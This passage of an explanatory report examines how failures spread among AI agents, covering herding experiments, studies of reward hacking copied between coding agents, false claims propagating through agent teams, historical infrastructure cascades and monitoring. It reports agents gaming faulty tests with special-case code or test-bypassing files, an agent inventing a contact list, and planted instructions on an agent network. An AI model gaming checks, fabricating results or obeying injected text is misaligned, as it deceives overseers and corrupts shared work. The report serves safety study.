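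Barr was also concerned about bank deposits. Customers' agents could watch for higher interest rates or signs of trouble at a bank and move money automatically, leaving the bank and its regulators less time to react. Suppose 100,000 customers each keep $10,000 at a bank, and 30% of them use agents that switch banks when another pays half a percentage point more. A rival that raises its rate that far could draw away $300 million at once. If the agents' thresholds ranged from a quarter of a point to two points, the same offer would move only some of the money, and the bank would have time to raise its own rate. Deposit insurance gives customers less reason to flee a failing bank, but it would not stop agents from leaving a sound one for a better rate.

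## AI agents that copy one another: experiments on herding and cheating

Agents that can see one another's choices may copy them, which the models in Ross and colleagues' scenario experiment could not do. Herding, in the strict sense, means following others' visible choices instead of one's own judgement. It can create a feedback loop, because each copied choice gives the next agent one more to follow.

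### The Music Lab experiment

To measure herding, researchers need to know what a group would have chosen without it. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment that provided this baseline, using 14,341 participants and 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants entered an "independent world", where they saw only the band and song names. Others entered one of eight "influence worlds", which also showed how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

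In the experiment, which became known as Music Lab, a song could succeed in one world and fail in another, and this happened more when the site listed the most downloaded songs first. If people had ignored the counts, the eight worlds would have ended up much alike. The songs that did best in the independent world rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

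### Thirteen models choose songs

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 168,480 AI agents. They ran each of 13 models in 17 worlds: one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each. In half of the influence worlds, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received, with the songs in random order (weak influence). In the other half, the most recommended songs also appeared first (strong influence).

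Each agent received a short description of a listener, including age, country and favourite kinds of music. It picked four songs from the 48 titles, read their lyrics and decided which of those four to recommend. A high count could therefore lead more agents to read a song's lyrics and also make those agents more likely to recommend it.

The researchers compared each influence world with the independent one by calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is a song's share of the recommendations in the influence world and q its share in the independent world, the divergence is the sum over all songs of

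p × ln(p / q)

The sum is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. On average, the agents' divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

These ratios overstate the difference. Suppose two songs each get half of the recommendations in the independent world. A shift to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.020, and a shift to 80% and 20% gives 0.193. The second shift is three times as large as the first, but its divergence is more than nine times as large.

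A simpler measure of unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds. By this measure, models that answer without reasoning step by step were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people, and three of them were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

### Early leads that lasted

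Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether a song's later success depended more on its appeal or on the first few choices. The table shows two correlations for each group. The first compares songs' shares in the influence worlds with their shares in the independent world, and the second compares the choices of the first 30 participants with everyone else's. A value of 1 would be a perfect match.

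| Group | Influence | Match with independent world | Match with first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Weak | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| People | Strong | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | Strong | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Strong | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Strong | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In the worlds that used Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the first 30 agents almost entirely determined the ranking, and the other 690 repeated it. Treating the final counts as 720 independent judgments would therefore be badly misleading.

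Human choices moved back towards the independent ranking. In 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, downloads matched that ranking better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the agents, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. A longer experiment might have shown some correction among the agents.

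More capable models followed the crowd less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85. GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, and Gemma 3 4B more than eight times as much. Under weak influence the correlation was −0.55, just short of conventional statistical significance. This is more encouraging than the finding by Kim and colleagues that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. Better models may make more similar judgements independently but copy each other less. None of the 13 models is among today's strongest, which may herd less on a task this simple. Hashemi and colleagues caution that harder tasks, or rewards for agreeing, could increase herding again.

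### Why the human comparison is only qualitative

The agents and the people did different tasks. People listened to music by real bands, sampled as many songs as they liked and decided whether to download them. The agents read computer-generated lyrics, had to pick exactly four songs and made recommendations. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 songs, divergence fell, so the four-song limit explains some of the herding. Under weak influence, people saw the songs in a grid and agents saw a list.

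In the independent worlds, where no one saw a count, the agents' recommendations were already much more concentrated on a few songs than human downloads were, perhaps because one model was playing every listener.

One of the differences probably makes people look more susceptible than they were. In randomly ordered lists, people strongly favoured songs near the top, whereas most models hardly did. Some of the human herding under strong influence may have come from people not reading to the end of the list. Only an experiment in which people do the agents' task could show how large the gap between people and models is. The comparisons between models are more reliable, because all 13 did the same task.

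### Cheating on a faulty test

Copying a crowd's taste in songs does little harm, but agents may also copy behaviour that their instructions forbid. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether they do, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

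Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer. For example, if the program should add two numbers, the test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program would fail that test, but an agent could cheat by adding a special rule that returns 5 for those inputs. The instructions banned such rules and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

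Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system automatically labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably overstates the effect of copying. The teammates were working on the same problem, and a problem that tempts one agent to cheat is likely to tempt the others. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

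| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Having one accepted cheat to copy still made a large difference. But 44% of the gpt-5.6-luna agents in teams cheated without one, compared with 7% of those working alone. This was probably because of a sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. Cheating that starts this way is a common-cause failure, because every agent reads the same sentence, and copying then spreads it in a cascade.

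Agents might copy an accepted cheat because it suggests that cheating is allowed or because it shows them a method that works. The effect of the sentence supports the first explanation, since the sentence contained no method. But showing lone agents a working cheat from an unnamed source also raised the number that cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, so both explanations are probably partly right.

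### Rejections and warnings

Most agents who saw a cheat labelled "rejected" still cheated, so permission is not the whole explanation. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record, 59 cheated.

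Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early and appeared in the team chat. After a chat warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note that an honest agent placed above its own code in the record had almost no effect.

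Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might work better than labelling them, because it would also remove the method of cheating, but nobody has tested this.

Starting a new conversation seems to remove most of the habit of cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated 70% of the time on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the time for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

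### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw, without labels, the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The other 191 were free to choose.

On the first of two problems, 11% of these agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. The average growth per round was

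(30 / 11)^(1/3) ≈ 1.4

If every cheat had come from copying, this would mean a loop gain of about 1.4. At that rate, cheating would have reached every agent within four more rounds, so the spread would have had to slow as fewer honest agents remained.

But most of the 11% of agents who cheated in the first round cannot have been copying the planted cheater, because at most six of the 191 agents, about 3%, had it as a neighbour. Some may have reacted to seeing honest code fail. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty.

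This makes the loop gain uncertain. Suppose 8% of agents would cheat each round with nothing to copy. A gain of 0.9 would then be enough to raise cheating from 11% to 30% in three rounds, and cheating would eventually level off. If only 2% would cheat, the rate among agents with no cheating neighbour, the gain would have to be about 1.3. Copying clearly mattered, since 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, but the data are not enough to tell whether cheating could have kept growing through copying alone.

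Warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. No agent cheated in the 3,055 submissions for the second problem, which made up about a third of the network experiment. The model and the rules were the same, so the growth rate of cheating measured on one programming problem may not apply to others.

### Why studies rank the models differently

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and another study found that an earlier Anthropic model was far more likely to copy cheats than the OpenAI model it was compared with.

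In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained two small models until they cheated, then gave their code to other models as examples for new tasks. One of the small models mostly cheated by adding a settings file that made failed tests appear to pass. Claude Opus 4.7 copied this in 51.5% of its submissions after three examples and 84.9% after ten. GPT-5.5 did so in under 1%.

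GPT-5.5 looked less trustworthy when it could try again. If its first program failed and it received the test report, it went on to cheat in about 15% to 30% of cases when the examples came from two of the three sources, and in under 5% when they came from the third. Most models were less likely to copy a bare command that ended the tests early than to copy the settings file, perhaps because the command looked unrelated to the task while the file looked like ordinary testing code.

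The two studies used different models, cheats and tasks, so they do not contradict each other. But a model's good result on one kind of cheat is weak evidence about how it will respond to another.

Hu and colleagues also derived a formula for whether a rare cheat will spread. Each agent sees k examples of code that passed the tests. Let θ be the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u the chance that it passes when none is. If a small fraction x of the passing code is cheats, an agent sees one with probability of about kx and so cheats with probability kxθ. The fraction of cheats in the next round's passing code is therefore about kxθ / u, and the growth factor is

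R = kθ / u

With five examples and a θ of 0.1, R is 0.63 if agents pass honestly 80% of the time, and the cheat dies out. If they pass honestly only 25% of the time, R is 2 and the cheat spreads. Difficult tasks are more dangerous because fewer of the examples are honest work. Vaid's faulty tests are the extreme case, since no honest program could pass them, so every accepted program was a cheat.

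### Factual errors in cooperating teams

Agents can also spread a mistake without any temptation to cheat. *From Spark to Fire*, the study of planted errors in six software frameworks, contains a model of how this happens. Suppose that each time an agent reads a colleague's mistaken message, it adopts the error with probability β. If it reads messages from n mistaken colleagues, the probability is

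1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

In teams where everyone read everyone else's messages, the best estimate of β was 0.37. An agent would therefore pick up an error 37% of the time if one colleague held it, and 75% of the time if three did.

Agents that have adopted an error drop it with probability δ in each round. A rare error at first grows if

βρ > δ

where ρ measures how densely messages circulate. In a team of five where everyone reads everyone, ρ is 4. If four workers exchange messages only with a coordinator, it is 2. The estimates of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so both kinds of team were far above the threshold. These estimates come from tests with a random code word, however, and may show how readily agents repeat text more than how readily they believe it.

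The rule also misses cascades that spread without a feedback loop. In a one-way chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the rule predicts no growth. Yet in the two frameworks arranged as chains, the planted error reached 89% and 100% of the agents.

The main test made it easier for the error to spread, because the researchers wrote it into the first agent's own instructions as a believable but outdated notice that a data source had moved. When they instead put a plain false claim in an ordinary message, it rarely corrupted the team's final result, except in one set-up, where it did so in 47% of runs. A false claim presented as company policy succeeded in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. In the two frameworks with a coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, but one planted in a worker reached only 10% or 16% of agents on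 average.

### Blocking false claims between agents

The remedy in *From Spark to Fire* is a program that checks messages between agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to its sender with the evidence and a request for a correction. The fastest setting lets uncertain claims through with a warning, while the strictest setting checks them all against outside information.

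The table shows averages for three frameworks under attack. "Self-review" means agents checked their own messages before sending them. Costs are per usable result without the planted error.

| Method | Runs that avoided the error | Tokens (units of text processed) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Fastest setting | 89% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Strictest setting | 94% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

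The fastest setting provides most of the benefit with much less than half the tokens the strictest one uses. Blocking false claims was essential, because when the program identified them but let them through, only 3% of runs avoided the error, about the same as with no protection. Two rival methods kept the error out of more than three quarters of the results, but mostly by disrupting the work, and under a fifth of their runs produced something both usable and correct.

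The program needs a reliable source to check claims against, and the researchers built one for these tasks. A team doing original work will often make claims that no source can confirm, and the program must then either delay those claims or let them through unchecked.

### What a test of one agent misses

A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have seen it cheat 7% of the time and could not have predicted from that how it would behave in a team. Testing how the model responds to other agents' choices would help, but the group's behaviour can still depend on the group's starting conditions.

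De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, demonstrated this with groups of 50 agents. They repeatedly chose one agent at random, told it how many of the others held each of two opinions and asked for its own. Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed the curve

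½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity (unrelated to the β for factual errors) and h is the model's own preference.

Suppose β is 2 and 95% of the agents start with the second opinion. For a model with an h of 0.1, an agent facing an even split chooses the first opinion 60% of the time, but the group stays stuck, with 96% to 97% holding the second. For a model with an h of 0.5, an agent facing an even split chooses the first opinion 88% of the time, and this stronger preference is enough to overcome the starting majority. If all the agents reconsider together in each round, the share holding the second opinion falls to 83%, 66%, 32% and finally 3%.

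The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck, although a group asked about renewable energy and fossil fuels always returned to favouring renewables. The researchers call the stuck groups "misaligned", by which they mean only that the groups held the opposite of the opinion they would have reached from an even split. People disagree about the right answers to some of the questions.

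A temporary disturbance can also have a lasting effect. In a test with one pair of opinions, De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents, added 35 whose opinion never changed, and then removed those 35. The group kept its new opinion, much as a metastable failure continues after its trigger is gone. No agent remembered the earlier rounds, so examining the agents one at a time would not have revealed what had happened.

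Group size also matters. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which randomly paired agents earn points by choosing the same word. They recorded how models respond to every possible short history of the game and used those responses to simulate large groups. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups settled on "his" over "her", while groups of two other models settled on "her", although individual agents of all four models started with nearly the same preference.

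Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, nearly every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That word was not always the one a single agent preferred. For one pair of words, Llama agents favoured one word individually and in small groups, but favoured the other in groups of six or more.

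## What the cases share, and which mechanisms would recur among AI agents

Most experiments with AI agents use small, artificial settings. They can show that a failure mechanism is possible, but not how it would develop in systems that people depend on. Routing, markets and cloud services have a longer record of failures, and the table compares seven.

| Case | Trigger | Feedback loop | Correlated strategies | Shared dependency | Safeguard that made it worse | What stopped it |
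|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route leak through Verizon, 2019 | A customer passed on split prefixes | None | Routers all prefer the smallest block | Verizon's connections | None | DQE stopped the announcements |
| Stock market crash, 2010 | A very fast sale of futures | Sales raised volume, which sped up sales | Fast traders sold together | Index futures, which guided other prices | Firms' own risk limits, probably | Buyers returned after a five-second pause |
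| Hedge fund losses, 2007 | Probably the sale of one large portfolio | Losses forced sales, which caused losses | Similar portfolios | Similar data and risk software | Lenders' limits | Other investors bought on the fourth day |
| Crypto crash, 2025 | A tariff announcement | Forced sales lowered prices | Many borrowed long positions | Binance's token prices, in the later part | Liquidation engines | On Hyperliquid, mainly a backstop buyer |
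| AWS outage, 2025 | A program deleted the live address plan | Expired attempts lengthened the queue | Lease managers all tried to recover at once | DynamoDB | Clean-up program and health checks | Engineers restored addresses and limited new work |
| CrowdStrike crash, 2024 | A rule used the 21st field | None | Identical code | The Falcon sensor | The sensor's early start | CrowdStrike withdrew the file and technicians deleted copies |
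| Cloudflare outage, November 2025 | An oversized file | Retries, after the main repair | Software with the same limit | One file for every server | A gradual database change, which hid the cause | Engineers restored an older file |

In every case, many parts of the system responded in similar ways. Some cases also involved feedback loops, but the route leak and the CrowdStrike crash caused damage without one.

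The cases differ most in how the damage reached each part. In the route leak, each network took the bad routes from a neighbour, so a single network that refused them would have protected those beyond it. Disconnecting Windows computers from one another would not have stopped CrowdStrike's file, because each computer received it directly from the company. A common-cause failure also affects only the group that shares the fault, and a supplier can list that group in advance, whereas a cascade can reach organisations that have never dealt with the one where it started.

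The AWS and Cloudflare outages began as common-cause failures and then set off cascades. The AWS disruption continued for more than 11 hours after engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses.

People ended four of the seven failures by hand, and the first step of the repair alone took one to three hours. Only the markets could stop automatically or had buyers with a reason to step in.

### How often these systems work

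Researchers study these incidents because they were failures, so the table cannot show how reliable the systems are. It also overstates how often safeguards make matters worse. Six of the seven rows include one that did, but a safeguard that works usually leaves no famous incident to investigate. For example, few people noticed the Cox route leak of May 2025 because signed records exposed nearly all of the bad routes.

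By rough calculation, these failures took up a small share of the systems' operating time. American stock exchanges are open for about 1,640 hours a year, and the 2010 crash and recovery took 34 minutes, or about 0.03% of that time. Huang and colleagues counted 15 major AWS outages in a decade. If each had lasted as long as the one in October 2025, together they would have taken up about 0.25% of the decade.

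These percentages measure time, not harm, and they do not show whether the systems could survive a larger shock.

Figures on AI agents have the same problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a finding that about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from agents failing to coordinate, but this doesn't show how often such systems fail. Many experiments are also designed to provoke trouble, for example with unanimous false commentary or a test that no honest program could pass.

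### Which mechanisms carry over

Metastable overload carries over most directly to AI agents. It needs a service with limited capacity, users that retry after a failure, and work that keeps using capacity after it has become useless. Agents that call a busy service meet these conditions, and agents in Anthropic's queue test wrote programs that flooded the system with requests.

Layers of agents could make this worse. Suppose an agent tries a task up to three times, and each time it asks a second agent for help. The second agent also tries up to three times, and each time it runs a program that sends up to three requests. One task can then lead to 27 requests. By Huang and colleagues' formula, a service that can answer 1,000 requests a second would be certain to recover only if its normal load were below about 37 requests a second (1,000 / 27).

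A route leak occurs when a network passes on a route it should not and the receiving network accepts it because of who sent it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the same weakness in agents. An agent without permission to do something can ask one that has it, and the second may comply because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a request. Networks also have a financial incentive not to leak routes, while an agent usually loses nothing by forwarding a false claim.

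Correlated strategies are well documented in models, but they do harm only when acting alike strains something the agents share, such as a price, a bank's deposits or a daily allowance of paid requests. Each agent gains by using a shared allowance freely, but all of them stop when it runs out. There can also be far fewer independent decision-makers than agents. Security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each.

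Copying requires agents to see what others have done, and a lasting record makes this easier. The experiments show that copying can be strong but depends heavily on the model and the task. For example, one model spread a cheat through a network on one programming problem but did not cheat at all on the next.

Other mechanisms apply less well to AI agents. Forced selling needs borrowed money and a limit that compels a sale, so it would affect only agents that trade with leverage. The routing conflict in BAD GADGET requires fixed preferences that form a circle. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder, related problem: conversational loops in which agents keep exchanging messages without finishing the task. Such a loop mainly wastes computing, and a limit on the number of messages ends it.

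Shopping agents could produce a larger oscillation. In a hypothetical case, thousands of them switch to the cheapest electricity supplier at once, the supplier raises its price, and they all switch again. Giving the agents different switching thresholds would damp the oscillation, as in the bank deposit example, and so would making them wait before switching again.

### Model providers as a shared dependency

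Agents from many developers run on models from a few companies, so an outage at one company can stop all the agents that use its models. Several such outages occurred in the autumn of 2026.

| Date | Company | What failed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Anthropic | Several Claude models, including access for outside developers | About 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 3 September | SpaceXAI | Grok on the web, on phones, on X and for outside developers | Up to about 3½ hours |
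| 3 September | OpenAI | ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex | 34 minutes, then a second period of errors |
| 29 September | Anthropic | Conversations, then sign-ins and new agent sessions | About 1 hour |
| 11–12 November | OpenAI | New runs of Workspace Agents | 9 hours 42 minutes |

The three outages on 3 September overlapped. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages at these services are common but rarely hit all three at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners", without naming them. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue", and OpenAI blamed a routing error.

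According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, errors at Anthropic began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's outage at 13:30. The close timing would fit a shared dependency, but nobody has confirmed one. Microsoft's cloud service, AWS and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents at the time. OpenAI's trouble started more than an hour later and had a different stated cause, so its overlap with the other two may have been a coincidence.

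A business that used one of these companies as a backup for another was affected in much the same way whether or not the failures had a common cause. Backups can also link otherwise separate providers. Suppose two providers can each handle 100 requests a second and normally receive 70. If one fails and half of its customers' agents automatically switch to the other, the second provider receives 105 and requests start to fail. Retries then add to the load, so the backup arrangement causes a second failure. There is no evidence that this happened on 3 September.

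An agent following a sensible routine could have lost access during the outage of 29 September. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) records that the company first told users they might be asked to sign in again and that retrying might work. By 15:00 UTC a second fault was blocking sign-ins, and the advice had become "please don't sign out". A program that responded to errors by starting a new session would have lost a connection that was mostly working again. Anthropic also warned that some messages sent during the hour might not have been saved, so one agent in a team could have acted on an instruction missing from the record the others used.

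Outages can affect agents without affecting other services. APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage* (2026) describes the November failure as preventing users from starting new Workspace Agent runs. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026) had listed simultaneous errors in 14 parts of its developer service, including the part for agents.

Companies' status logs list their own products, so they leave out most of the effects on customers' businesses. These outages show that several services can lose a shared dependency at once, but not that the failures then spread among the customers' agents. An outage is also easier to notice than a faulty model update that changes agents' decisions but leaves them running, because an outage stops the agents. Such an update could affect every agent that uses the model.

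Agents also depend on shared tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on public servers that offer tools to agents. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If coding agents built on similar models make similar mistakes, separately published tools may have the same flaws.

### May's limit on random systems

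The ecologist Robert May showed in *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972) that adding links makes a random system less stable, although more links between agents may seem to make a group more robust by giving each agent more sources to compare.

May considered S parts, each of which would return to its resting state on its own after a small disturbance. A share C of the possible pairs are linked. The links have random strengths, positive or negative, with an average of zero and a typical size of s, measured against each part's own tendency to recover. If S is large, the system is almost certainly stable when

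s√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left side is greater than 1.

In a system of S parts, where any two interact with probability C, each part is affected by about SC others. Some of these effects are positive and others negative, at random, so they partly cancel, and their combined effect grows with the square root of SC. The system stays stable as long as this combined effect is weaker than each part's own recovery, which May set at 1.

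A group of 100 agents with 10% of the pairs linked and a typical link strength of 0.3 has an SC of 10. Multiplying the square root of SC, about 3.16, by the link strength gives 0.95, which is below the limit of 1, so the group is stable. If the group grows while the share of pairs linked and the typical link strength stay the same, it reaches the limit at about 111 agents. Adding a dozen agents would therefore make the group unstable, even though no agent or link had become worse.

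This limit need not apply to real networks, because their links are not random. If influence runs only one way, no disturbance can return to where it began, and the system settles however strong the links are. Gao and Rexford's hierarchy of customers and providers uses a similar principle. But a one-way chain can still pass an error to every agent in it, as two of the frameworks in *From Spark to Fire* did.

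Links may also weaken as their number grows. Suppose each agent divides a total weight of 0.9 equally among its neighbours. With ten neighbours, each link has a strength of 0.09 and May's expression is 0.28. With 40 neighbours, the expression falls to 0.14, so more links make the group steadier.

Correlated strategies have the opposite effect. In the earlier example of 100 agents with ten neighbours each, if every link has a strength of 0.2 and a random sign, May's expression is 0.63 and the group is stable. If all the links push the same way, their effects add up instead of partly cancelling, and the total is 10 × 0.2 = 2, twice the limit. This is the most important difference for AI agents, because the evidence suggests their responses are far from random.

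In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) propose a similar boundary for groups of language models, beyond which the group becomes unstable even if every model behaves as intended. They expect its position to depend on how the models are connected, how hard their reasoning is to inspect and how far their goals diverge. They add that removing links reduces the spread of errors but also gives other agents fewer chances to correct them, a drawback that May's formula omits. They give no formula for the boundary and leave experiments to later work.

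We can't yet use May's inequality to judge whether a real population of agents is safe, because nobody knows C or s for one. The inequality also covers only small disturbances, and a server that recovers from every minor surge can still fall into a metastable failure after a large one. It doesn't cover failures that can happen without links between computers, such as the CrowdStrike outage, in which the same file crashed each computer separately.

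### Better models copy less but make more similar mistakes

Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models follow the crowd less, while Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors. These findings are compatible because Kim and colleagues tested models that could not see one another's answers, and counted only the questions that both models got wrong.

Better models can therefore share fewer mistakes overall but still be worse at catching each other's mistakes. The table uses invented numbers for 100 questions.

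| | Two weaker models | Two stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from each model | 40 | 10 |
| Questions both get wrong | 20 | 7 |
| Same wrong answer | 10 | 5.6 |
| Chance that the second repeats a given mistake by the first | 25% | 56% |

The stronger pair gives the same wrong answer about half as often. But when one of the stronger models makes a mistake, the other is more than twice as likely to make the same one. An organisation that replaced both models would see fewer errors and might conclude that its cross-checking had improved, when it had become weaker.

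If both findings hold more widely, better models should reduce cascades that spread by copying more than they reduce common-cause failures. Shared mistakes would then cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

The first finding is less certain than the second. Choosing songs is an easy task, and Claude Opus 4.7, a capable model, often copied one kind of cheat in Hu and colleagues' experiment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also cites Zhu and colleagues, who found that an agent's confidence in its first answer is strongly related to how much it later conforms. If less confident agents conform more, a better model may resist the crowd on tasks it finds easy but follow it on tasks near the limit of its ability, where people would most want a second opinion.

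### The case against the analogy

A serious objection to the comparison is that routers, trading programs and liquidation engines follow fixed rules, whereas AI agents can read context, explain themselves and take instructions. The program that sold futures in May 2010 ignored the price, but an AI agent with the same job could have noticed the fall, paused and asked its owner what to do. Agents can also warn one another in plain language, and such warnings sharply reduced copying in Vaid's experiments.

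The ability to read context helps an agent avoid a danger only if the context contains information about that danger. The hedge fund managers of 2007 were intelligent and could read the news, explain their decisions and telephone one another, but they could not see how many other funds held the same shares. An AI agent in their position would have lacked the same information, however well it reasoned.

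Agents also often fail to use the context they have. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together, each with its own computer and memory. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, looking for the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found the file treated it as evidence that the list was real. People repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist, but they searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours, before a person ended the search.

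That is a single case, but other studies had similar results. Barrak tested a chain of agents that planned a task, carried it out and reviewed the result. A bad plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier mistakes. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that agents summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when instructed to protect it.

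An agent's written reasoning can help people find the cause of a failure, but it does not always match what led to the action. Adding a supervising agent may not solve the problem because, as Bisconti and colleagues point out, it can share the biases of the agents it watches.

An agent that understands the context may also leave the action to a simple program. In Anthropic's queue test, agents wrote programs that followed their rules regardless of context, as the futures program had.

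Because agents act on language, they can also fail in a way that routers cannot, by obeying instructions hidden in a web page. One assessment of Moltbook counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts for other agents to follow.

The objection is therefore weak against shared dependencies and overloads, because an agent cannot reason when its model is unavailable, and good judgement does not add capacity to an overloaded system. It is stronger against false claims and bad examples, because an agent that checks its sources can stop them from spreading. An organisation can rely on this only as far as its agents actually check their sources, and showing that they can is not enough evidence that they will.

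### The record of real agent cascades

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a large cascade among deployed AI agents with different owners. The closest cases fit only part of that description. The agents in AI Village spread a false belief among themselves, but there were only four of them and one organisation ran the project. Moltbook's agents had many owners, but the count of 506 covers attempts to plant instructions, not agents that obeyed them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also mentions confirmed security incidents involving malicious instructions hidden in add-ons for agents, but it does not describe infections spreading from agent to agent across different owners.

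Older pricing software is an example of companies' programs interacting harmfully, though not of a cascade. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that adopted automated pricing. In local markets with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by roughly 36%, although the programs had no way to communicate. These programs were not language models, and the result was a steady state in which drivers paid more.

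One reason for the clean record is that few organisations have connected agents in ways that would allow a large cascade. In July 2025, Reid and colleagues expected companies to begin linking agents from different departments, so that an agent handling a new employee's paperwork could deal directly with those setting up computer access and pay. A year later, their institute consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that planned coordination between agents was still rare outside coding. Agents that dealt with the public usually had narrow tasks, and often only one was active at a time. The consultations covered a limited selection of companies, so they may have missed more adventurous users.

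That could change quickly. In January 2026, Mastercard introduced a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases, and Visa and the payments company Stripe launched similar services around the same time. These services let agents with different owners make binding transactions with one another.

A cascade could also have gone unrecognised. When a failure spreads across several companies, each may see only a small local fault, such as an odd request or a wrong entry in a file, and their separate logs may not be enough to show that these faults are connected.

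Even a complete record would be too short to be very reassuring. Suppose 50 large networks of agents had each operated for a year without a cascade. If each network had a 6% chance of a cascade per year, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none.

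## What monitoring could catch a cascade among AI agents

To catch a cascade among agents with different owners, a monitor would have to combine observations from many places early enough for someone to act on them. Engineers and researchers have tried this for internet routing, cloud services and markets, with mixed results.

### Public detectors of route leaks

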